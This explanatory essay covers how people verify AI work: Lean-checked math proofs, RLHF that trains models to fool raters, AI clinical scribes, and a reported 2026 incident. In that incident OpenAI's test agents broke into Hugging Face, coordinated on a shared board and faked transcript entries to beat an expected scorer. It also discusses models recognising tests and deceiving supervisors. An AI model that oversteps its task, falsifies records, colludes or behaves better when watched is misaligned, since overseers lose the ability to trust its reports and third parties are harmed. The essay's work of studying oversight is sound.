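OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof works roughly like this.

1. A person or an AI system writes the definitions and the statement to be proved in Lean.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, broken into very small logical steps.
3. A computer checks that every step follows from the earlier ones, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

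If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from the definitions and the basic assumptions of the system. This holds whether the proof's author was careless, brilliant or dishonest, and whether or not any person can follow the proof. A source link gives a clinician a much weaker guarantee.

People still have to check that the formal statement says what the paper claims. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, gives a suitable example in the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. In symbols:

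∀*n* [(*n* is odd and *n* > 5) → there are primes *p*, *q*, *r* with *n* = *p* + *q* + *r*]

The symbol ∀ means "for every". Suppose somebody mistakenly writes "there is an odd number *n* greater than 5 such that" instead. The single example 11 = 3 + 3 + 5 would prove this statement, and Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the statement is trivial. A reader can find the mistake by reading one line, whereas the mathematician Harald Helfgott's argument for the real conjecture runs to more than 500 pages. The reader also has to check the definitions and make sure nobody has added a convenient assumption, which can take considerable expertise in advanced mathematics.

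Two disputes in the autumn of 2026 show that the statement, the paper and the announcement may not match. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, and published both a paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) finds that the code does not match the paper. The code often sets stronger conditions on the derivatives (rates of change) of functions than the paper does, so a computer check of a lemma under those conditions does not verify the paper's version.

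Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study of the mismatch between the Lean code and the paper, thinks it is unlikely to invalidate the result. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, he says that the Lean code probably contains a solution but that the paper contains something different. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but mathematicians who read the paper to understand it may be studying an argument that nobody has verified.

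OpenAI's later claim about Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe forces between particles, raised a different problem. OpenAI said in October that its model had proved that the theory exists mathematically, which it described as part of another million-dollar prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post openly hostile to OpenAI, argues that the Lean code establishes a weak kind of existence that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. The post's central objection does not depend on an error in the proof, because a valid proof can establish less than its press release claims. A follow-up post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, complains that the outside assessments of this material mainly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the written claims. That check is necessary, but it does not settle whether the written claims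 amount to what OpenAI announced.

### How far the checking had got by December 2026

Problems appeared within a day of the October release. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 more, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If someone had tried to write the faulty argument in Lean, the check would have failed at the sign error.

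In late November, Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Quanta Magazine had put the share at about a third earlier that month, though the two may have counted differently. By either count, most results had only a written argument. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of these to be right or fixable, but said that some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that the unformalized ones might have faults.

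That is a lower standard than OpenAI set for a smaller release in August. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company said it had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, and that it took responsibility for their correctness.

Nobody appears to have published how many of the 722 manuscripts outside mathematicians have read and accepted. A Lean proof reduces the need for such a count, but someone independent still has to compare each formal statement with the claim in the paper. That is far less work than checking the proofs, but it is still a lot for hundreds of results in dozens of specialities.

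The supply of formal proofs is growing quickly. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days in the summer of 2026 to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By November the company said it could do the same in 30 hours. A formal proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture followed that month. But AI formalization is not always reliable. Meta's attempt in May to formalize 26 textbooks was full of errors.

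Formal proofs can also help correct published work. Axiom Math, a startup, said it found 96 errors, all minor and fixable, in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. No person had ever fully understood that proof, which covers tens of thousands of pages. Clinical researchers have a similar problem when they score a summary against a chart that is wrong, but they have no proof checker like Lean to find the mistakes.

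A superhuman task can therefore have a strong reference, and the person who consults it need not be able to do the task. This is possible in mathematics because a claim can be stated exactly. Some clinical claims come close, such as a drug dose in a summary, which a computer can compare with the prescription list. But nobody can write down in Lean that a summary contains everything the next doctor needs, or that a patient is ready to go home.

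A formal proof also doesn't show what somebody chose to leave out. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, mathematicians can verify individual successes but can't tell which kinds of problems the model can't solve.

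## Models trained on human approval

Lean rejects an invalid proof no matter how convincing it looks, but people sometimes approve convincing mistakes. When developers train a model on people's approval, the errors that remain may be mostly the ones that raters miss, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. These errors fall between ordinary and strategic ones because the check influences them, but only through past training.

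The usual way to train on approval is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which works in three steps.

1. People rate a model's outputs, or choose the better of two.
2. Developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict those judgements.
3. They adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

The reward model learns the raters' blind spots along with their good judgement. If raters rarely notice a certain kind of error, the reward model will rarely penalise it, and step 3 will do little to remove it.

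### A worked example

Suppose a summarizer makes two kinds of error, each in 2% of its summaries. Type A might be a nonsensical dose, and type B a "possible" diagnosis presented as established. Checkers catch 80% of type A errors and 10% of type B errors, and a round of training removes those same shares. Type A then falls to 0.4% of summaries and type B to 1.8%. In 10,000 summaries with at most one error each, the number with errors falls from 400 to 220. If checkers still catch the same share of each type, the number they catch falls from 180 to 50.

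| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A errors | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| Type B errors | 200 | 180 | 162 |
| All errors | 400 | 220 | 170 |
| Errors that checkers catch | 180 | 50 | 23 |
| Share of errors caught | 45% | 23% | 13% |

The first round of training cuts the total error rate from 4% to 2.2%, but it also halves the share of errors that checkers catch. If a type of error starts at rate *r* and checkers catch it with probability *c*, its rate after *n* rounds is *r*(1 − *c*)ⁿ. With more rounds, the share caught approaches the catch rate for the type of error that checkers are worst at finding, which is 10% here.

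A hospital sees only the errors its checkers find. In the example, the number found falls by 72% after one round, while the real number falls by 45%. Planting errors would not reveal this difference if the hospital kept planting the old half-and-half mixture. Checkers would still catch 45% of the planted errors, so the hospital would estimate that the batch contained about 111 errors when it contained 220.

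The checkers had also missed 220 errors before the training. The two numbers match because, under the assumption, training removes as many errors as the checkers used to catch. If clinicians stopped checking after the first round, as many errors would reach patients as before, and clinicians who continued would remove only 50 more. Checking would add much less protection than it used to, even though the clinicians were just as careful.

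The example is optimistic in that neither error becomes more common. Training could increase type B errors if raters preferred them, for instance because a firm diagnosis reads better than a tentative one.

### The 2024 experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words) and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a short program to solve a problem.

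Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering judged the story answers. They could read the story but had only three minutes per question. Ten students who could program in Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct judgements.

The researchers trained two versions of the story model. One used a general reward model built from the preferences of chatbot users, and the other used one built from people's ratings of similar arguments. They had no suitable collection of ratings for programming. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

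| Task | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so the higher approval came mostly from people accepting more wrong outputs. They weren't putting in less effort. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after the model's training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

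Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but the trained one's inventions, such as statistics, were more believable to people, and it contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied more on testing it, and its faulty programs could pass every test they wrote. In one example, a program that passed all of their tests passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but people could easily see its errors.

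Wen and colleagues also tried a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Such a probe could detect faulty programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write them in response to a signal, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval. A detector that works on planted deception may therefore fail on errors that training produces unintentionally.

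### A dispute over the evidence

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the training setup produced much of this result. While trying to build on the experiment, they noticed that their trained model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, always A or always B.

The cause was in the code, which cut each story down to a few hundred words before the model received it. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened versions didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. When a model can't find the right answer and its reward depends only on how its argument sounds, it can learn little except how to sound convincing.

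Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gap between reward and correctness disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. In the programming task, they found milder cuts that affected about a third of the problems, and they would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of that result. So the 2024 experiment still shows that people can become worse at judging a model after it is trained, but it is poor evidence that ordinary training has this effect.

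*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting long texts is common outside the largest companies, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to mimic people without time to check long documents.

The second point is a weak defence of the paper, which had presented its setup as standard practice, but it describes hospitals rather well. A reward model trained on the ratings in the Dutch study of discharge summaries would have the same handicap, because the raters could not see the full charts.

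Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk. They say it has already appeared in commercial systems that developers trained on feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from paid annotators. Clinicians who edit and sign AI drafts at work are users in this sense.

### Newer models

The closest recent parallel to the worked example is *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), in which volunteers had 20 seconds to judge whether a statement matched a picture. An error counted as *obvious* if at least four of five people caught it, and *elusive* if most people missed it or needed longer to find it. For example, calling a cloudy sky clear is an obvious error, while calling a boat wooden when the picture hardly shows its material is an elusive one.

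They then trained three models with rewards for correct answers. The one they later tested with people made 58% fewer mistakes than before on questions about obvious errors, but only 36% fewer on questions about elusive errors. Its overall accuracy rose from 60.7% to 77.3%, but the share of its false statements that people caught fell from 70% to 60%.

This training didn't use raters' approval, so the result can't confirm the RLHF mechanism. It suggests more broadly that errors people spot easily may also be easier for a model to learn to avoid. If so, after almost any kind of improvement, the remaining errors could be harder on average for checkers to spot. The human test had only ten participants and 100 false statements per model, so the ten-point drop is uncertain.

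Pang and colleagues also tried a remedy, which was to penalise mistakes more heavily on questions that people find hard to check. In simplified form, the reward for an answer is

*R* = *C* − λ(1 − *a*)(1 − *C*)

Here *C* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *a* is the share of people who judged that item correctly, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 1, a mistake that 80% of people catch carries a penalty of 0.2, and one that 10% catch carries a penalty of 0.9. People caught 77.2% of the false statements from the model trained this way, and its accuracy was also slightly higher. A hospital could copy the idea, but someone would first have to find the errors its clinicians miss.

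Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a limit to the mechanism. They used language models as judges to train smaller models on short factual questions, with "I don't know" as a permitted answer. When a judge rewarded a single wrong answer, the trained model memorised it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. The judge's treatment of a whole category carried over much more strongly. One judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The trained model refused to answer 98% of the questions of this kind that it had previously got right, and its overall accuracy did not reveal the loss.

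This evidence suggests that the assumption in the worked example is more realistic for a recognisable kind of error than for scattered mistakes. If clinicians habitually deleted tentative diagnoses from AI drafts, a model trained on their edits might start leaving them out for every patient, including those for whom they mattered. This is speculation based on small models answering trivia, but such a loss would be hard to notice because it would be an omission.

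Other recent work is suggestive but not decisive. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the same problem for automatic checkers, such as software tests. It derives conditions under which rewarding whatever a flawed checker accepts raises the reward while lowering correctness. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained only to persuade found dishonest shortcuts and could also become worse at detecting made-up claims. If one model both writes and critiques summaries, as some have proposed, the same training could damage both skills.

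Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found that the share of answers with invented citations rose from 4.8% in untuned models to 56.7% in models that developers had trained further, partly on preferences. An evaluator that counted sources without looking them up would have preferred the second group. But the increase was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted, and the models may have been following instructions to give sources. His conclusion on whether training for reward caused the increase is "possibly, but not proven".

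### Training on clinicians' ratings and edits

Clinical summarizers probably have this problem too. Many use general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which developers had already trained on human preferences. Researchers have also trained clinical models directly on clinicians' judgements. In *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024), three internal medicine physicians read three versions of each note, picked the best and the worst, and corrected factual mistakes in the best one. The researchers trained the model on these choices in two rounds. Physicians who look for factual mistakes are better raters than chatbot users, but the training still rewards only what they notice.

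Edits are easier to collect than other feedback because clinicians make them anyway, but any error they leave in place counts as approved. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, each planted error went unnoticed by most of the physicians, so a model trained on their edits would usually have received no correction for it.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, found a different problem with edits. They studied 30,000 visits documented with a commercial AI scribe and estimated that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. Most of these changes may be correct. A clinician may add a laboratory result that arrived after the draft, or something a nurse mentioned outside the visit. But a model trained on the edited note learns that such notes contain laboratory results, and may invent one for the next patient.

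To test this, the researchers trained three small models to write hospital discharge summaries. They had no public collection of real edits, so they used GPT-5.5 to revise each draft to match the summary a clinician had written. Training on all the edits made the summaries more like the clinicians' own, but less faithful to the notes. On a five-point accuracy scale, one model fell from 3.39 to 1.94. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and judged the untrained model's version better supported by the notes in eight cases.

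Jeong and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to identify unsupported edits and undo them before training. This kept most of the improvement and largely prevented the loss of faithfulness. The filter's judgments matched those of clinicians on about three quarters of the edits the clinicians checked, so some unsupported edits probably remained.

Well-meant corrections can therefore teach a model to fabricate, and the fabrications would be hard to spot because they would resemble what clinicians really write. The experiment used simulated edits and does not show that any company has trained a product on raw edits. Most of the researchers list an affiliation with Abridge, so at least one maker of AI scribes knows about the problem.

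### Notes that raise the bill

Companies that sell note-writing software care about the approval of hospitals as well as clinicians, because hospitals decide whether to buy it. In the United States, the note also affects how much a hospital can charge. Insurers pay more for office visits billed at a higher level, and the level depends partly on how long or complex the visit was, according to the note. Advisory Board (2026) explains that the software can raise billing by documenting visits more fully, suggesting codes that a physician might have left out, and freeing time for more patients.

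*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who adopted scribes with those who did not. *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* (Becker's) reports that adopters each gained about $3,044 a year at Medicare rates and that insurers did not refuse more of their claims. Adopters billed about 5.8% more relative value units, which determine much of a physician's pay, and saw 2.8% more patients a week. If the two figures are comparable, about half the increase in units came from extra visits and the rest from billing more per visit. UCSF, where the study took place, notes that it covered one health system and that the adopters were volunteers.

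A second analysis suggests a larger shift. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, by the data company Trilliant Health, covers six health systems that had adopted scribes. According to HLTH (2026), the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points in all six between 2018 and 2024. Much else changed in those years, so the scribes may not have caused the whole increase.

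The higher bills may also be more accurate. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, says clinicians had probably been billing too little, partly because their notes were incomplete. In Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, Riverside Health in Virginia also attributes its higher billing levels to more complete notes.

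The commercial incentive is well documented. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and billing, quotes a 2025 announcement in which the vendor Ambience Healthcare says its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". HLTH mentions another vendor that advertises about $13,000 a year in recovered revenue per clinician. That is more than four times the gain in the UCSF study, though the two figures may not cover the same payers.

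Higher billing after adoption and a commercial interest in higher billing are therefore both documented, but the influence of that interest on what the models write is only a possibility. Billing data can't settle the matter, because a scribe that records everything accurately and one that exaggerates slightly would both raise bills. The influence also wouldn't require a company to train its model on revenue. If hospitals keep the products that earn them more, products that favour fuller and more serious descriptions will tend to stay in use, even if nobody intended them to write that way.

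Clinicians are also unlikely to correct a sentence that makes a visit sound slightly more complex, because it is rarely dangerous and deleting it takes time and may cost money. In the worked example's terms, this would be a type B error.

### What the chart still exposes

An error that survives training because raters missed it can still be found by comparing the summary with the chart. Training can make "drug allergy" sound more convincing in the summary, but the note will still have "possible drug reaction". In the worked example, hurried checkers catch 10% of type B errors, but a clinician with the whole chart and an afternoon might catch most of them.

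Clinical summaries can be checked against the full charts, unlike many of the answers a superhuman system might give. Their errors also don't change when somebody is watching, so a random audit would give a fair estimate of the errors in the summaries nobody checked. But auditing 200 summaries of long emergency charts would take nearly 800 hours of reading, so few hospitals would do it often.

If a developer then trained the model on the auditors' findings, the same process would begin again with the errors that auditors miss. The summaries would improve because the catch rates would start higher, but the hospital would need to keep some audited charts out of the training to find out what errors remained.

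The chart is a weaker safeguard against a scribe, because the scribe writes part of it. If the scribe's note describes a longer examination than took place, a later summary may repeat the description and link to the note as its source. Only a recording of the visit, or the memory of someone who was in the room, could reveal the mistake.

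## AI agents that broke their instructions in 2026

A scribe writes part of the chart that someone may later use to check the scribe's work. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands on a computer, write nearly all of the record of what they do. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and some of them tried to falsify the record of what they had done. This is the closest known case to the strategic systems that worry safety researchers.

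### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the *flag*, by exploiting one particular flaw in a program. The instructions prohibited any other method. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate them from the internet and one another.

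Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI states that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents given an impossible task often looked for a way to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for other agents in a shared internal service. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used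 login credentials they had found online, took control of parts of the company's production systems, and copied private data and code. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and that other agents were doing the same. Ethical objections occasionally limited what an agent did. For example, one agent dropped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset after another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

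Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents four days later, when staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Either company would have taken longer to establish the link from its own records alone.

### A check that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI did not check how agents obtained them. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and took it to mean that an automated scorer would read each *transcript*, the record of an agent's reasoning and actions, and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Many of the agents' larger projects on the board were attempts to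 get past this imaginary check.

This fits the earlier definition of strategic behaviour, because the agents acted on how they expected the scorer to check them, even though their expectation was wrong. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag for their task, because its appearance in a transcript would give them away. Some developed ways to fake commands or results in transcripts. METR found such fakes in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. A classifier found clear interest in tampering among at least 20% of the agents, and looser criteria had earlier put the share at around 50%.

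All the faked entries that METR found were small, obvious tests, and it found no agent that had used the technique to pass a task. However, many of the most active agents stopped suddenly on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs, so nobody knows what they would have submitted.

The agents were mainly trying to fool software. They rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by people, and did so poorly. OpenAI's investigators reached a similar conclusion. The clearest examples involved outsiders, as when an agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a temporary diagnostic. The incident is therefore good evidence that current models can respond strategically to a check they expect, but much weaker evidence that they try to deceive the people who oversee them. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would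 have done something worse in other circumstances.

The agents also shared what they learned about the scoring. Some that were near the end of their run arranged for this information to reach the board after they had stopped, which could not help them and might have made them fail. A checker normally treats each output as a separate case, but when agents pool information, they may learn something from each check about the next one.

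### Logs compared with charts

The investigators had two main records, a copy of the message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The copy contained about 1.2 million entries because the agents had split files into many pieces.

Like patient charts, most of the transcripts were far too long to read, often many millions of tokens. Even a transcript of two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. That is about 25 times as long as the median emergency patient's chart. If all 1,300 were that length, one person would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them.

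The important difference is who writes the record. Clinicians write most of a chart, and a summarizer that can only read it cannot change it. But the agents wrote the messages on the board, and their reasoning and commands make up much of the transcripts. A faked result in a transcript is therefore like a laboratory result that the summarizer itself typed into the chart.

The two investigations seem to disagree about how far the tampering got. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, while METR writes that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received. OpenAI may have meant only that no agent rewrote an earlier entry. METR found no agent that had managed to do that, only agents that had faked results as they were being recorded. Anyone relying on such logs would want to know whether OpenAI also ruled out this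 second kind of tampering, because the faked result will match the transcript, so comparing the two won't expose it.

The message board may also have changed before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR found agents that tried to delete or edit messages but none that succeeded. It thinks significant changes are unlikely but cannot rule them out.

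METR's check of whether the transcripts were complete is worth copying. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. In the final set, it identified the agent for 99 messages and the exact action for 93. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected failed a similar test. OpenAI repeated that test with more messages, estimated that the earlier set covered only about 30% of the activity, and then supplied the larger final set.

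Hospitals could use the same method to look for gaps in patients' charts. They could draw 100 prescriptions from the pharmacy's system and count how many appear in the charts. Comparing summaries with charts can't reveal these gaps. The method needs a second record written by someone other than the first one's author. METR only partly had one, since the agents wrote both the board and much of the transcripts.

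A record also has to reach someone who will act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, for instance, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using an internal service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time.

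### Reading the logs with one of the models involved

The investigators had six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, searching every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or evading security checks. Other agents then read the highest-rated examples and wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. The investigators read selected passages and tried to check the rest. METR estimates that this work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

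The investigators faced the same problem as a clinician with an AI summary, but on a much larger scale. They had a short account of a record they could not read, and the account was sometimes wrong. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. An early search for deception missed all the faked transcript entries, and a later search designed to find them overlooked some, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

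The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described the malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. The first agent's write-up resembles a clinical summary with an omission. Every statement in it could have been true, but a reader who relied on it would have missed the most important fact.

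The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found no specific case of these agents lying, but says that it can't rule out that they did and might not have noticed if they had. Using a model to investigate itself has the advantage that Saunders and colleagues sought when they had a model critique its own summaries, but a model that was willing to cooperate with other agents in July might do so again when reading about them.

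A different company's model would have been better for at least some of the searches, though confidentiality might have made using one difficult. Researchers could also plant known deceptions in copies of the transcripts and count how many the analysis agents reported. Planted deceptions might not resemble real ones, but the count would be more informative than the researchers' impression that the analysis was mostly sound.

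METR also depended on OpenAI for access. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove confidential information, and METR acknowledges it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions. Its findings about the scale of the incident, which it could check against the message board, are probably more reliable than its findings about why the agents acted as they did.

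### What the agents were looking for

In July the usual explanation was that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test answers. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching its datasets for solutions that would let them pass. The article quoted a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's analysis and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's August report also describes the agents as trying to find the solutions online.

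METR puts more weight on the agents' interest in the scorer. Many agents already had a way to calculate the flag, and they hoped records of earlier tests would show how the scorer decided whether a flag was legitimate. The analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour with the most new arrivals and assigned each one every motive that seemed to apply.

| Apparent motive | Agents, out of 100 |
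|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis agents chose a single main motive for each case, assigning about 60% to the scorer and about 30% to solutions or records. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely, and they found the two motives hard to separate because an agent might want another agent's record for either purpose. Many agents joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, hoping to find something useful.

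An agent looking for answers is cheating on the task, while an agent studying the scorer is trying to get past the check, which is closer to strategic behaviour. But on either account the faked transcript entries were a response to an expected check, so the case for calling some of the agents strategic doesn't depend on the attack's purpose.

Training may have encouraged both motives. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that several kinds of cheating became more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. Training on human approval has a similar problem, since errors that raters miss survive, but here the reward came from an automatic test.

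### Reasoning as a record

Most of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Patient charts often lack anything similar. The discharge summary with the unexplained painkillers listed the drugs but not the reasons for them, whereas an agent's transcript usually includes at least some reason for each step.

In July the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer, and METR found no evidence that they disguised that reasoning. However, a scorer that read the whole transcript would also have seen these passages. METR's tentative explanation is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so training has given the models little incentive to write their reasoning for a grader.

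Models may not remain this frank in their reasoning. If a company began to penalise suspicious reasoning, its models could write less of it without changing their behaviour. Reasoning can also become hard to follow even when a model isn't trying to conceal anything. METR's researchers were already unsure what parts of some passages meant. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had become harder to monitor.

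Even readable reasoning can leave things out, as a summary can. If a passage describes a plan to deceive, that is strong evidence that the model intended to deceive, since it has little reason to invent such a plan. The absence of a plan is weaker evidence of good conduct, and weaker still if checkers can't follow much of what the model writes.

### Models that recognise a test

A check can also fail because the system behaves better during it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The best-known evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. In tests, its rate of covert actions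 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

However, the models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. The researchers found that recognizing a test reduced covert actions and that not recognizing one increased them, so they could not rule out that this recognition explained part of the improvement.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how large that part could be. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *r* when it doesn't recognise a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share *q* of the tests, the rate the researchers observe is

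*r*ₒ = *r*(1 − *q*)

For test recognition alone to explain the drop from 13% to 0.4%, the trained model would have to recognise about 97% of the tests. That seems high, so the training probably did change the model's behaviour. But if the model recognised half the tests, its true rate would be 0.8%, twice the observed one. Researchers usually estimate the share of tests recognised, *q*, from the model's reasoning, so this correction is hard to apply when the reasoning is hard to read.

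Tests can also overstate how often models will misbehave in use. After the July incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments on how often agents in ExploitGym tried to compromise systems outside their task. With the software and instructions from OpenAI's coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate under the plainer instructions it uses in research. The product's instructions tell the model to stay within bounds, which is the obvious explanation for the drop. If the result holds up, the July test overstated how the same models would misbehave in OpenAI's products, though it was still strong evidence of how they behave without those instructions. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, and it designed the measurement after the incident.

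### Telling a slip from a falsification

All these calculations assume that a checker can tell which errors are strategic, but in practice the same sentence could be a slip or a lie. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a long consulting project in which one language model worked through 14 linked tasks and another supervised it. Unexpected events put the first model under pressure, for instance by contradicting its earlier estimates or removing data it needed. When the project ended, a third model, the auditor, read the whole record and labelled each step as deceptive or not.

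The share of steps in which the auditor found deception ranged from 21% to 79% across the 11 models. It sorted the cases into falsification (inventing information), concealment (withholding it) and equivocation (avoiding a direct answer). Falsification was the most common type for most models. Clinical summaries, by contrast, had more omissions than fabrications, but this difference may arise because the auditor noticed inventions more easily.

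An auditor that saw the whole record up to a given point found 7.1% more deceptive cases than one that saw only the step after each event, a small improvement. Some of the extra cases were omissions or false statements that appeared several steps after the event. Clinicians face the same difficulty with a slowly falling haemoglobin level.

In one example from the study, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give a reference number when it cited a document. The model kept leaving the number out, and eventually wrote that it had "internalized the requirements" while still citing incorrectly. Xu and colleagues treat this as showing an intent to misrepresent its compliance. But intent is hard to judge here, because a model that was bad at the citation format and good at polite replies would have produced the same text. The auditor's severity score makes intent even harder to judge,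 because it reflects both how large a deception seems and how deliberate it seems.

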